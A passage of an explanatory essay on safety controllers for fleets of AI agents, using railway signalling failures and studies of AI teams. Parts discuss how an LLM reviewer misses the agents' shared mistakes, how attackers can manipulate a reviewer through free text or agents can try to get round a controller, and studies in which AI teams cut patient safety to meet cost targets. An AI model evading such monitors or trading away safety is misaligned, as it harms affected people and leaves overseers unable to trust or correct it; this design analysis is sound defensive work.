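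Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) describes a separate draft law that would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for handling traffic violations committed while a car is driving itself. If those violations include illegal stops, carmakers would have a stronger reason to make their cars stop in good places.

### What a halted software agent leaves behind

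Halting a software agent can do harm, even though it takes up no road space. The agent often has work in progress, and other people and programs may depend on it.

Suppose an agent is moving $2,000 between accounts at different banks, and has withdrawn the money from one but not yet deposited it in the other. If the controller halts the agent at that point, the fleet has not overspent, but the money is in neither account and a bill may go unpaid.

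An agent that holds a lock on a shared file can block every other agent that needs the file. Engineers often make such locks expire, but then a slow agent can resume and write to a file that another agent now holds, which is the same kind of accident that the five-minute rule caused on the early railways. To prevent this, the lock service can give each holder a higher number than the last, and the file store can reject any write that carries an old number. Railways have no equivalent, because nothing at the entrance to a section can reject a train once it arrives.

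Halting can also leave a system exposed. If an agent has installed an urgent security update on 120 of 200 servers when the controller stops it, attackers can still break into the other 80. Reversing the 120 updates would restore a consistent state but leave all 200 servers vulnerable. This task needs fail-operational behaviour, for example by having a second agent or an ordinary program finish the updates.

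### Compensating for unfinished work

Database engineers have a method for long jobs that may stop halfway, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987 under the name "saga". They divide the job into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, and give each step that may need reversing a compensating transaction, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on, that makes up for it. The system then aims to produce either

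*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

or, if the job fails after step *j*,

*T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁.

For instance, a purchasing agent reserves a hotel room, buys a train ticket and then tries to register its user for a conference. The conference is full, so the system cancels the ticket and then the room.

Compensation does not fully restore the earlier state. The railway may keep a $30 cancellation fee, and the hotel may have turned another guest away before the cancellation. The controller has to include cancellation fees in the money it commits, or the cancellations could take the fleet over budget.

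A compensating transaction can fail, perhaps because the hotel's website is down, so the system must be able to repeat it safely. Cancelling a booking twice must have the same effect as cancelling it once, or a retry after a lost reply could lead to a second refund.

The order of the steps matters, so designers put the ones that are easy to cancel first and delay the irreversible one as long as possible. After that step, they allow only steps the system can retry until they succeed. In the example, the agent should hold the room and the seat, then pay the non-refundable conference fee, then confirm the room and the seat, provided the holds last long enough.

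Some actions have no real compensation, and the operator can only reduce the damage.

| Action | What the operator can do afterwards | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve a room | Cancel it | A fee |
| Pay the wrong supplier | Ask for the money back | A loss, if the supplier refuses |
| Email a confidential file | Ask the recipient to delete it | The recipient's knowledge of it |
| Delete the only copy of a file | Nothing | The loss of the file |
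| Publish a password | Change the password | Whatever an intruder did first |

For these actions, the controller has to do its work beforehand, by refusing them, delaying them or asking a person.

### Winding down an agent

Sagas deal with one job at a time. An operator also needs a wind-down procedure, an agreed sequence for taking a whole agent out of service. It might go like this:

1. The agent accepts no new tasks.
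2. It finishes its current step if it can do so within, say, 30 seconds.
3. The system completes or compensates for each unfinished job, according to a choice the operator made when designing it.
4. The agent releases its locks and hands over any work that must continue.
5. The controller cancels the agent's remaining authorities.

The controller has to treat these steps differently from new work, because refusing every request after a stop would also block the cancellations. It could issue each agent an extra authority in advance, valid only for cancelling that agent's own bookings and releasing its own locks. The agent could then wind down even if it lost contact with the controller.

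An orderly wind-down is a bad idea if the agents are the reason for the stop. During the attack on Hugging Face, giving the agents half a minute to finish their current step would have prolonged the attack by half a minute. The operator should instead cut such agents off at once and have an ordinary program carry out the compensating actions, using records that the agents could not alter. The operator therefore needs both an orderly stop and an immediate one, and has to accept that the immediate one leaves more to clean up.

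### Stopping the whole fleet

For a spending limit alone, premise 5 is almost trivially true, since a fleet that buys nothing never exceeds its budget. But the invariant that the controller enforces usually doesn't cover the harm from stopping. "Stopped cars never block every route to a hospital" is also a global invariant, and no car can maintain it alone, because whether one more stopped car blocks the last open route depends on where the others are. A minimal risk condition designed for one car can therefore fail when a hundred cars use it.

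Software fleets have the same difficulty. If 1,000 agents all cancel their bookings at once, they may overload the booking service they need to do so. Keeping the fleet running in a degraded mode can be just as hard as stopping it. If the controller responds to a fault by sending every action to a person for approval, and each agent proposes one action every ten minutes, there will be 100 requests a minute. If each review takes a minute, the operator needs 100 reviewers available at once.

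Shared faults make such mass stops likely enough to plan for. On railways, faults in shared software have stopped trains across whole countries. An operator can rehearse a mass stop by halting its fleet at a quiet hour and counting the unfinished payments, the locks still held and the requests waiting for a person. Premise 5 holds only if the operator has designed a safe state for each task and those states are still safe when all the agents enter them at once.

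## When the controller itself fails

Premise 6 is that the controller does not fail dangerously. If the controller stops, the agents get no permissions, which is a right-side failure as long as the fleet has a safe state. If it is wrong, it may permit an action that breaks the invariant. An attacker who takes it over can cause either kind of failure on purpose.

A central controller can easily become a single point of failure, a component whose fault alone defeats a protection or stops the whole system. The usual remedy is to add another component that can take over from the controller or check its work. This doesn't help against common-cause failure, in which several components fail together because they share a fault, an input or a design. Poland had 33 separate control centres, signallers in Wales checked the computer's data, and one stretch of track in Hong Kong had three controllers,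 but failures still occurred in all three places.

### A date error stops trains across Poland

Between 3:30 and 4:00 a.m. on 17 March 2022, signalling control failed at 19 places on the Polish network, according to OX.pl's *Ogólnopolska awaria na kolei. Utrudnienia także w Cieszynie* (2022). All the centres that failed had equipment from one manufacturer, Alstom, whose Polish chief executive blamed a "time formatting error". *Funkcjonowanie systemów zarządzania kryzysowego na kolei* (2024), a report by Poland's state audit office, NIK, found that the supplier had loaded a software update that made the centres' computers encode the date wrongly.

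The fault also appeared abroad. Poland's infrastructure minister said it had affected India, Singapore and possibly Pakistan, while Dawn's *Computer glitch disrupts rail services in Europe, Asia* (2022) reports that Alstom's Italian branch named Thailand and India. Failures in several countries on the same day suggest that a particular date or time triggered the fault.

The many kilometres between the centres could not protect them against a shared software fault. If each of the 33 centres had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day, the chance of exactly 19 failing that day would be about 10⁻⁴⁸.

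Published figures for the size of the failure look inconsistent, mainly because they count different things.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 33 | Polskie Radio's *Trains delayed and cancelled as Poland’s rail system breaks down* (2022) | Control centres that malfunctioned |
| 13 of 23 | NIK | Regional departments with failures in their area |
| 820 km | TVN24's *Major traffic control outage halts trains across Poland* (2022) | Affected track, as the operator estimated it on the day |
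| 1,123 km | NIK | Affected lines, as the auditors counted them later |
| About 80% | TVN24, quoting the minister | Rail traffic affected |

Gazeta Pielgrzyma's *Przywrócono ruch części pociągów. PKP dalej walczy z usterkami* quotes the operator's deputy chief executive as saying that one centre controls from a dozen or so to several dozen kilometres. Both distances are consistent with this, at 43 and 59 km per failed centre. The lower one was probably an early count.

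The 80% makes more sense as the share of traffic affected, as the minister put it, than as the share of lines where traffic stopped, as NIK writes. NIK's 1,123 km is only about 6% of Poland's roughly 19,000 km of railway. However, NIK found above-average delays at stations that handle more than 85% of the country's daily passengers, and many of those stations were far from any failed centre. A failure on 6% of the network therefore disrupted most of the traffic.

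Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* reports 457 cancelled and 1,328 delayed trains. The delays averaged about 97 minutes. Engineers still had five centres to restore at 3 p.m., according to infoilawa.pl, and the disruption lasted until the next morning. Alstom said that passengers were never in danger, so this was a right-side failure. It was still harmful, because it came three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, when refugees were relying on Polish trains.

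Some people suspected hackers, but Alstom denied any cyberattack and called time-formatting errors a known phenomenon, in a statement quoted by Radio Kielce (2022). The infrastructure ministry pointed out that the signalling computers run on closed networks in sealed rooms, though it also asked the security service to investigate (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2022). A closed network protects against outsiders but not against a faulty update from the manufacturer.

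An operator that ran its agent controller in ten data centres would have the same weakness if it updated all ten at once. Updating one first and waiting a few days before updating the rest would catch many faults. It would miss a fault that appears only on a certain date, so engineers should also run each new version with its clock set ahead.

### A restart loses the speed limits

The Cambrian lines in Wales were Britain's pilot for the European Train Control System. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train its movement authority, which includes any temporary speed restrictions. In October 2017 there were seven restrictions, all of them to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming. Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) traces how the trains stopped receiving them:

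1. The radio block centre kept temporary restrictions in memory that a restart erased. A separate server had to send them again each time.
2. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had designed that server to Safety Integrity Level 2, but the task required level 4. To make up the difference, the designers relied on the signallers. After a restart, the signallers had to compare the restrictions on their screen with a printed list before they let trains run.
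3. This check was useful only if the screen showed what the radio block centre actually held. The specifications didn't state that the data for the screen needed its own path through the software. The programmers gave both jobs, sending the restrictions and updating the screen, to one part of the server's program.
4. At about 11:10 p.m. on 19 October, a train asked for a stretch of track that it had already released and another train now held. The radio block centre restarted, as its designers intended when authorities conflict.
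5. The part of the program that did both jobs had failed, probably because of a corrupted database. It sent no restrictions, and the screen went on showing the data from before the restart, with green flags to indicate that every restriction was in force.
6. The system let the signallers resume normal working, and they did so at about 11:19 p.m. Three trains ran the next morning without anyone reporting a problem. The driver of the fourth reported a fault after passing through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h.

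Nobody was hurt, but someone using a crossing would have had only six seconds to get across with a train coming at 80 km/h, instead of the 16 they should have had at 30 km/h.

The signallers' check was meant to be a second layer of protection, but the fault that lost the restrictions also made the check pass. The sequence began when the radio block centre responded correctly to a conflict between two trains by restarting. The restart was meant to be safe, but it exposed a dangerous fault elsewhere.

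There were signs of the failure. The flags on the screen normally turned red, disappeared and came back one at a time. This time they all came back together, but nobody had told the signallers to watch for that. In laboratory tests, the fault also produced an error message on a terminal in the equipment room, where nobody normally worked.

Reviewers missed the weakness partly because the safety case relied on documents from a French high-speed line that was still under development. Signallers on that line had no terminal for checking restrictions, so the supplier changed the French radio block centre to keep the restrictions in permanent memory, which happened to remove the weakness. The supplier could have made the same change in Wales but considered the signallers' check sufficient. The independent assessor had asked for a full assessment of the French version, then accepted a review by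 the French railway that predated the change to permanent memory.

Simon French, the chief inspector at the Rail Accident Investigation Branch, concluded that "digital railways need to detect when they have failed" and tell the people who need to know. The investigators suggested doing this by either monitoring the part of the program that failed or giving the screen a separate source of data.

An agent controller could easily have the same fault. Suppose it reloads its spending limits from a database after a restart, and the operator's dashboard reads the same database. The dashboard would then show a $5,000 limit even if the controller had loaded none. Before the Cambrian lines returned to normal, staff sent a test train through slowly while its driver confirmed that the restrictions appeared in the cab. A fleet operator could similarly have a test agent request a $5,001 payment after every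 restart, and keep the other agents waiting until the controller had refused it.

### A backup controller lets two trains collide

Hong Kong's railway company, MTR, ordered new signalling for its Tsuen Wan Line with three controllers instead of the usual two. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Updated background brief on upgrading signalling system for railway lines* (2021) explains that MTR specified the third to make the system more reliable and available. Controller A ran the trains, controller B kept an up-to-date copy of A's data and could take over immediately, and controller C was there in case both failed.

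*Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), by EMSD, the city's railway regulator, describes an understandable design choice that went wrong. If C had copied all of A's data, an error in that data could have disabled all three controllers. The contractor, a joint venture of Alstom and Thales, therefore left six kinds of data out of the copy. One was data on conflict zones, places such as crossovers where two trains must never be at once. When C took over, it was supposed to rebuild this data from the trackside equipment and its stored records.

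In July 2017 the contractor changed the software and introduced a programming error that kept C from running the routine for rebuilding the conflict zones. The design documents listed some of the data that C would not copy but omitted the conflict zones, so the later checks missed the error. The contractor also never fully tested conflicting routes with C in charge, in the factory or on the line.

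At 2:44 a.m. on 18 March 2019, with no passengers on the line, MTR was using 34 trains to rehearse a simultaneous failure of computers A and B. Computer C took over without any record of the conflict zone at the crossover outside Central station. It let two trains onto the crossover, where one travelling at 19 km/h hit the other, which was travelling at 31 km/h. One driver pressed the emergency stop button too late to prevent the collision. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day.

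Refusing routes by default did not help, because C treated missing data about a conflict as if there were no conflict. A safer controller would refuse every route until it had confirmed that its list of conflict zones was complete. This looks feasible, since C's stored records included an identifier for each zone. A mathematical proof of the conflict-zone rules would not have prevented the collision unless it also covered how C rebuilt the list.

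MTR's independent safety assessor had been worried about the software for months. On 5 March, 13 days before the collision, the assessor repeated a warning that the chance of an unsafe incident was unacceptably high. MTR had already postponed the opening of the new system by six months, but it continued the rehearsals. According to EMSD's experts, nobody had clearly advised MTR to suspend the rehearsals, and the assessor's job did not include judging whether the system was ready for tests with trains.

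In its summary of the findings, the regulator, EMSD, criticised the contractor for not fully assessing the risks of adding C, and told MTR not to rely too much on the contractor. By 2021 the plan was to open the line with only A and B. The Standard's *MTR completes Tsuen Wan Line new signalling system switch services unaffected* reports that MTR switched to the new system in March 2026 and kept the old one as a contingency. The old system had the advantage of having run the line for years.

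Controller C was meant to run only when two other controllers had failed, so its faults could easily have stayed hidden until an emergency. Rehearsals are the best way to find such faults, and MTR was right to hold them at night without passengers. An operator of purchasing agents could rehearse switching to its backup controller using test accounts with no real money.

### Voting and shared faults

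Engineers often use redundancy, meaning more components than the job needs, to protect against random faults such as a broken memory chip. In two-out-of-three voting, three computers work out each decision separately, and an action goes ahead only if at least two approve it. A single faulty computer then can't approve a dangerous action or stop the fleet by itself.

Suppose each computer has a probability of 10⁻⁴ of wrongly approving a particular dangerous request. If the computers fail independently, the probability that two of them both approve it is

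10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸.

But the computers may share a power supply, a room or a maintenance crew, and any of these can make them fail together. The beta-factor model, a standard tool in reliability engineering, assumes that a fraction *β* of each computer's failures affects all the computers at once. If each fails with probability *q*, the probability that two fail together is

*P* = *βq* + [(1 − *β*)*q*]².

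With *q* = 10⁻⁴ and *β* = 5%, this is 5 × 10⁻⁶ + 9 × 10⁻⁹, or about 5 × 10⁻⁶. That is 500 times the figure for independent failures, and nearly all of it comes from the shared faults.

The table compares three arrangements. It assumes that each computer also has a 10⁻⁴ chance of being out of action when a request arrives.

| Arrangement | Wrong approval, if independent | Wrong approval, if 5% shared | Fleet stops, if independent | Fleet stops, if 5% shared |
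|---|---|---|---|---|
| One computer | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Two, and both must approve | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three, and two must approve | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Requiring two computers to agree makes wrong approvals much rarer but doubles the chance of a stop, because either computer can cause one. A third computer solves that problem. But if 5% of faults affect all the computers at once, adding more computers can't bring the chance of a joint failure below 5 × 10⁻⁶. To go lower, engineers have to reduce the fraction of shared faults, *β*, for example by putting the computers in different rooms with separate power supplies.

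Engineers usually set *β* by judgement, because joint failures are too rare to give a reliable count. For a programming error in software that all three computers run, *β* is effectively 100%. Given the same data, all three make the same mistake, so voting doesn't detect it. The mechanism that counts the votes can also become a single point of failure, so engineers try to keep it very simple.

### Programs written by different people

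Diversity is an attempt to make components fail for different reasons, for instance by having separate teams write the software. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested how well this works in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence problem, all from the same specification. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million inputs.

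The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and most of the others failed on fewer than one input in 1,000. If their failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 130 of the million inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, nearly ten times as many, including two inputs on which eight versions failed.

People who work separately tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult, so they make mistakes in the same places. Diversity was still useful, since most of the inputs that caused a failure did so in only one version. But the experiment is a strong reason not to multiply the failure rates of separately written programs as if their failures were independent. All 27 teams worked from the same specification, so an error in it would probably have affected every version.

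Diversity can also introduce new faults. In Hong Kong, the attempt to keep C's data separate from A's required the extra code that failed.

A better option may be a second protection that works differently and doesn't rely on the controller's software or data. If the purchasing agents pay from an account that holds only $5,000 and has no overdraft, the bank will decline any payment beyond that, even if the controller's count is wrong. The account limit protects only the spending invariant, though. Stopping two agents from editing the same file needs a separate check by the file store.

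### A checker that shares the agents' mistakes

Ordinary code cannot check some rules, such as a ban on misleading customers, so an operator may want a language model to review the agents' actions. If the reviewer is built on the same model as the agents, it may accept the same false claim or misread the same ambiguous instruction.

Suppose a fleet takes ten million actions a day and one in 1,000 is a harmful mistake, for a total of 10,000 mistakes a day. In tests, the reviewer catches 99% of mistakes. If it does equally well on the agents' real mistakes, it misses 100 a day. But if half of the real mistakes come from blind spots the reviewer shares with the agents, it misses all 5,000 of those and 1% of the rest. That is 5,050 a day, about fifty times the number expected from the tests.

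Using a model from another company should help, but perhaps less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree about 33% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

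The 60% is not a value for *β*, because a reviewer that can only approve or refuse has only one way to be wrong. The relevant measure is how often it errs on the same actions as the agents. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, addresses this more directly. It found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself.

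Both studies predate the models companies use now, so their exact figures are out of date. But if more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, better models won't necessarily solve the problem.

An operator can estimate the overlap for its own fleet by collecting mistakes its agents have made and measuring how many the reviewer catches. Mistakes that engineers invent may be easier to catch, because they needn't come from the agents' blind spots. The collection must also include mistakes found by someone other than the reviewer, such as those reported in customer complaints, or it will leave out the ones the reviewer misses.

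### The controller as a target

An attacker who takes over the controller can stop all the agents, approve whatever they propose, or delete the evidence, as the dishonest host did in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town. The attacker doesn't need to compromise the agents one by one.

Stopping a fleet may be the easiest of these, because operators want an emergency stop to work quickly. Polish railways have a radio signal for stopping trains in an emergency, and unauthorised people sometimes send it. NIK counted 561 cases in the first nine months of 2023, compared with 482 in all of 2022. The 2023 cases caused 1,494 minutes of delays, an average of less than three minutes each. Some may have been mistakes, since the railway responded in part by asking train companies for explanations.

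These false alarms did little harm on the railway, but a false stop could be much worse for a fleet of robotaxis, given what happened in San Francisco and Wuhan. Stricter checks on who may order a stop would prevent some misuse but could also delay a real emergency stop. A reasonable compromise is to let any one authorised person stop the fleet but require two to restart it or raise a spending limit. Someone with one stolen password could then halt the agents but not let them spend more.

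An attacker could also reach the controller through its supplier. The update that disabled 19 Polish control centres did so by accident, but someone who had taken over the supplier's systems could have sent a harmful one deliberately. The supplier itself may also have a motive to misuse its position. Zubrzycka-Wasil describes 30 Polish trains that would not run after a competitor of their manufacturer had serviced them. Hackers hired by the competitor found that the software would immobilise a train under certain conditions, such as after more than ten days at certain competitors' workshops. Their findings raised the suspicion that the manufacturer had deliberately disabled the trains to win back maintenance work. An operator that buys its agent controller from another company therefore needs to control when updates are installed and be able to return to an earlier version.

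An agent controller is also harder to isolate than a signalling computer in a sealed room. It has to keep accepting requests from agents, which may pass on text from attackers or try to get around the controller themselves. A controller that accepts only a few fixed fields, such as an amount, a recipient and an account number, is harder to attack than one that accepts free text. A language model that reviews messages has to read free text, so an attacker can try to manipulate its output through what the messages say.

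The operator can limit the damage from a takeover by giving the controller fewer powers. If the controller can only permit or block actions, an attacker who takes it over could approve a fraudulent payment but would still need an agent to propose it. If the controller also assigns the agents' tasks, the attacker can order an agent to make the payment, which is another reason to keep planning separate from checking.

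## One controller or several

A single controller can stop a whole fleet when it fails, which is a good reason to divide its job. None of the six premises requires the controller to be one machine, and railways divide control even within a large station. Limbrée and Pecheur (2019), in *A Framework for the Formal Verification of Networks of Railway Interlockings*, give two reasons. An interlocking must respond within a fixed time, which limits how much equipment it can manage. A Solid State Interlocking, for example, can handle at most 64 sets of points, 128 signals and 256 routes. Operators also don't want one fault to close the whole station.

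Dividing a railway among controllers works well because a collision happens at a particular place, so the controller there needs to know little about the rest of the network. Some rules for fleets are also local. If no two agents may edit the same file at once, two controllers can each take half the files and never consult each other. But a shared budget is not local, because every purchase reduces the same total. Two controllers would have to consult each other about every purchase or split the budget into allowances.

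### Handing a train over to the next area

In the European Train Control System, each radio block centre supervises the trains in its own area. If a train's authority always ended at the border until the next centre took over, every train would have to brake as it approached. UNISIG's *FIS for the RBC/RBC Handover* (2023), a specification from a group of signalling manufacturers, sets out the messages that neighbouring centres exchange to avoid this. In outline, a handover goes like this:

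1. The centre in charge asks its neighbour about the route beyond the border.
2. Once the route is ready, the neighbour sends a description of it.
3. The centre in charge extends the train's authority across the border.
4. When the train reaches the border, the neighbour takes over responsibility and issues all later authorities.

A train's authority to move still ends at the border if the neighbouring controller never answers. *HpC* (2025) presents a mathematical language for modelling moving systems. In its railway example, the controller requests a handover one kilometre before the end of its track. If the neighbour refuses, the first controller keeps control and slows the train.

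When a train passes from one controller to another, the first must remain responsible for it until the second has accepted it, so that someone is always responsible for the train. Similarly, if an agent moves between controllers while a payment is pending, the old controller should keep counting the payment until the new one confirms that the payment has been recorded.

### A border between two interlockings

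Engineers can verify neighbouring areas separately if they write down what each area must guarantee at the border. Limbrée and Pecheur give an example with two interlockings, XX and YY, that meet at a place called 10D. Either can send a train there, and the danger is that both do so at once.

Each interlocking has a flag that the other can read, and each flag is either free or locked. XX controls flag A and YY controls flag B. The contracts are:

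- If XX sends a train to 10D, A is locked and B is free.
- If YY sends a train to 10D, B is locked and A is free.

Suppose XX and YY both sent a train. A would be locked under XX's contract and free under YY's. It can't be both, so at most one of them sends a train.

The full method checks that the contracts together rule out a collision at the border, that each interlocking's program satisfies its own contract, and that each interlocking's neighbours satisfy the assumptions about them in its contract. Engineers can then change the routes inside YY without verifying XX again, as long as YY still satisfies its contract.

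Limbrée and Pecheur applied this to Ath, a Belgian station with three interlockings and 150 routes. The border checks took just over four minutes in total, while proving that no trains collide inside each part took between 9 and 43 hours. They also split one interlocking, with 68 routes, in two for the proof. The proof had not finished after three days when the interlocking was a single model, but the two halves took about 9 and 38 hours. *Verification of railway interlocking* reports that, at a smaller station, checking the border contracts took under 28 seconds when the two halves were treated separately, compared with 1,242 seconds for the whole. In *Compositional Verification of Railway Interlocking Systems*, Haxthausen and Fantechi (2023) proved that if a network is divided by their method and every fragment is safe, the whole network is safe.

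The example at 10D has a hidden environment assumption that each interlocking reads the current state of the other's flag. Over a real link, the reading may be slightly out of date. If XX and YY both locked their flags at the same moment, each could still read the other's as free and clear its signal, which is write skew again. To prevent this, XX can lock its flag, notify YY, and wait until YY confirms that B is free and will stay free. If both lock at once, neither gets a confirmation, and both trains wait until one interlocking gives way.

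### Trains that reserve their own track

*Formal Development and Verification of a Distributed Railway Control System* (Haxthausen and Peleska, 2000) describes a design with no central interlocking. It is based on a commercial system for small local railways, where a central interlocking would cost too much. A small computer called a switch box manages each set of points. Each train has its own computer, which requests the track it needs from the switch boxes and determines from their replies whether the train may continue.

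Suppose a train wants to enter a section that lies between switch boxes 1 and 2, and that trains use in both directions. It has to meet three conditions:

- The section's permitted direction matches the train's.
- Switch box 1, which the train is about to pass, has locked its points for the train.
- Both switch boxes have reserved the section for the train.

Once the train has passed switch box 1, that box deletes the lock and the reservation, so other trains can use its points. The train is still safe, because any other train also needs a reservation at switch box 2 to enter the section. If a train has not met the conditions by the last place where it can still stop, its computer applies the brakes.

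Haxthausen and Peleska proved that these rules prevent collisions and derailments for any number of trains on a network of any size, provided that every section has one clear direction towards each end of the line. They say that large high-speed networks need other, more expensive designs.

Each switch box acts as a small central controller for the track around it. Deadlock is still possible, because two trains approaching from opposite ends can each get a reservation at the nearer box and then wait for one at the other box. The paper leaves each railway to decide which train goes first.

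Metro signalling has since moved in this direction, with trains that exchange their positions directly and request track from trackside units themselves. Line 6 of the Qingdao metro in China opened with such a system in 2024.

### When the link fails

Controllers that share anything have to communicate, and communication sometimes fails. In 2002 Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved that if a network can lose messages, no system can guarantee both that every request gets a proper answer and that all its parts act as if they shared one up-to-date record.

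Suppose two railway areas, West and East, share a section of single track, and each area's controller can let its own trains into it. The link between the controllers fails while the section is empty, and then a train in West needs to enter. East's controller may or may not have granted the section to one of its own trains a second ago. West's controller has the same information either way, so it has to give the same answer. If it lets the train in, two trains may meet head-on, but if it refuses, the train may wait outside an empty section.

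| Rule while the link is down | Can two trains meet in the section? | Who can use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Both controllers may grant it | Yes | Trains from both areas |
| Neither may grant it | No | Nobody |
| Only West may grant it, by earlier agreement | No | Trains from West |

The third rule is the railway version of escrow. It also requires West to know that no train from East was in the section, or about to enter it, when the link failed.

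If one controller in West ran both areas, losing the link would stop every train in East, since none could get a new authority. With two controllers, losing it affects only the shared section. So an operator that expects broken links has a reason to divide control, as long as most of its rules are local.

Another option is to keep several copies of one controller and require more than half of them to approve each action. If a fault splits five copies into groups of three and two, only the group of three can keep approving actions. Kuperberg, Kindler and Jeschke (2019), in *Are Smart Contracts and Blockchains Suitable for Decentralized Railway Control?*, built a related system for Deutsche Bahn and tried it on a large model railway. Several computers keep a shared record of track reservations and vote on changes to it. The designers can choose how many votes a change needs, but with a threshold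 of two out of five, both groups in the earlier example could approve a train for the same track.

Kuperberg and colleagues distinguish between one organisation running a controller on several machines and several organisations running it together. Sharing control between organisations raises harder questions about who has authority and who is liable after an accident. Both arrangements add delay, because enough copies of the controller have to record a change before anyone can rely on it.

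### Shields for groups of learning agents

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, have faced a similar choice between giving a group of agents one shared shield against unsafe actions and giving it several. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Ingy ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, 2021) compares the two.

A centralised shield considers all the agents' actions together. If each of *n* agents has *k* possible actions, there are *k*ⁿ combinations. If ten robots on a grid can each stay still or move in one of four directions, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million, for every arrangement of the robots. Factored shields divide the job. If two shields each handle five robots, each has only 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations.

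Dividing the safety check among several shields permits fewer moves than using one centralised shield. Suppose one robot needs to cross the border between two shields' areas into a square that another robot is just leaving. A centralised shield receives both moves and can allow them. The shield on the near side has no information that the other robot will leave, so it has to make the first one wait.

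The more recent *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), by Asger Brorholt, Kim Larsen and Christian Schilling, gives every agent its own shield. It splits a global safety rule into local obligations, and each shield relies on what other shields guarantee. Limbrée and Pecheur's interlockings rely on each other in the same way. Splitting the rule cut the time to compute the shields from hours to seconds in the 2025 paper's case studies. The method works only if engineers can find local obligations that together imply the global rule.

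Many software fleets don't need to divide the check among several controllers to keep the number of combinations manageable. That number grows rapidly when agents act simultaneously and someone has to work out every safe combination in advance. Sterling's meta-agent takes one proposal at a time, and checking whether a purchase fits the budget takes one addition and one comparison, however many agents the fleet has.

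### Who is responsible in a team of AI agents

For rules that ordinary code can't check, the operator has to decide whether one AI agent should be responsible for the overall result.

In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues gave the same programming tasks to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine, a manager and eight coders. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to make a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Catching 95% would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

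The teams chose less safety than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. But on a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't infer much about a team from tests of one agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

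Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Coders kept to their own modules, so teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix harm when they found it. In the sepsis task, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker for the recommender.

The table gives the estimated improvement over an ordinary team in the sepsis task, across all five models.

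| Change | Increase in the share of cases caught |
|---|---|
| Use a single agent instead | 24 points |
| Name one coder as safety lead | 26 points |
| Have the manager write a safety specification | 15 points |
| Do both | 32 points |
| Add a group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) |

Combining the safety lead with the specification was the most reliable fix. The lead was responsible for the whole program and could edit any file, while the specification seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own modules. Peer review didn't reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. The study used only Claude models. Unlike trains under an interlocking, the other agents don't need the safety lead's permission to act, so the lead makes bad results less common without ruling them out.

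In that study all the agents had the same goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested agents that work for different people and share a scarce resource. They compared one coordinator that served everyone with a team of separate agents, one per user, that could message each other. The scores measure how much of the best possible result each arrangement achieved. For the clinic, they instead measure how often each arrangement booked the urgent patient in time and rebooked the patient who lost a slot.

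| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

These scores measure how well the groups used the resource, not whether they broke a limit. In the computing task, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead with no jobs of its own helped at every team size.

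A lead didn't help in a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. One user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did. The message with the request nearly always went out before the agent at the checkout placed the order, but that agent often hadn't read it. When the researchers reran failed attempts by Opus 5 teams, 46% succeeded with no changes, 47% when only a lead could check out, and 73% when the software blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages.

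Better instructions can also close the gap. With stricter rules for booking urgent patients, the Opus 5 teams at the clinic succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 84% for a coordinator without those rules.

Agents without a coordinator can also fail because they are too alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between shared services. For two models, groups used the services better when each agent received a different number than when all nine received the same one, although both conditions used the same numbers overall. Different numbers presumably kept the agents from all making the same choice.

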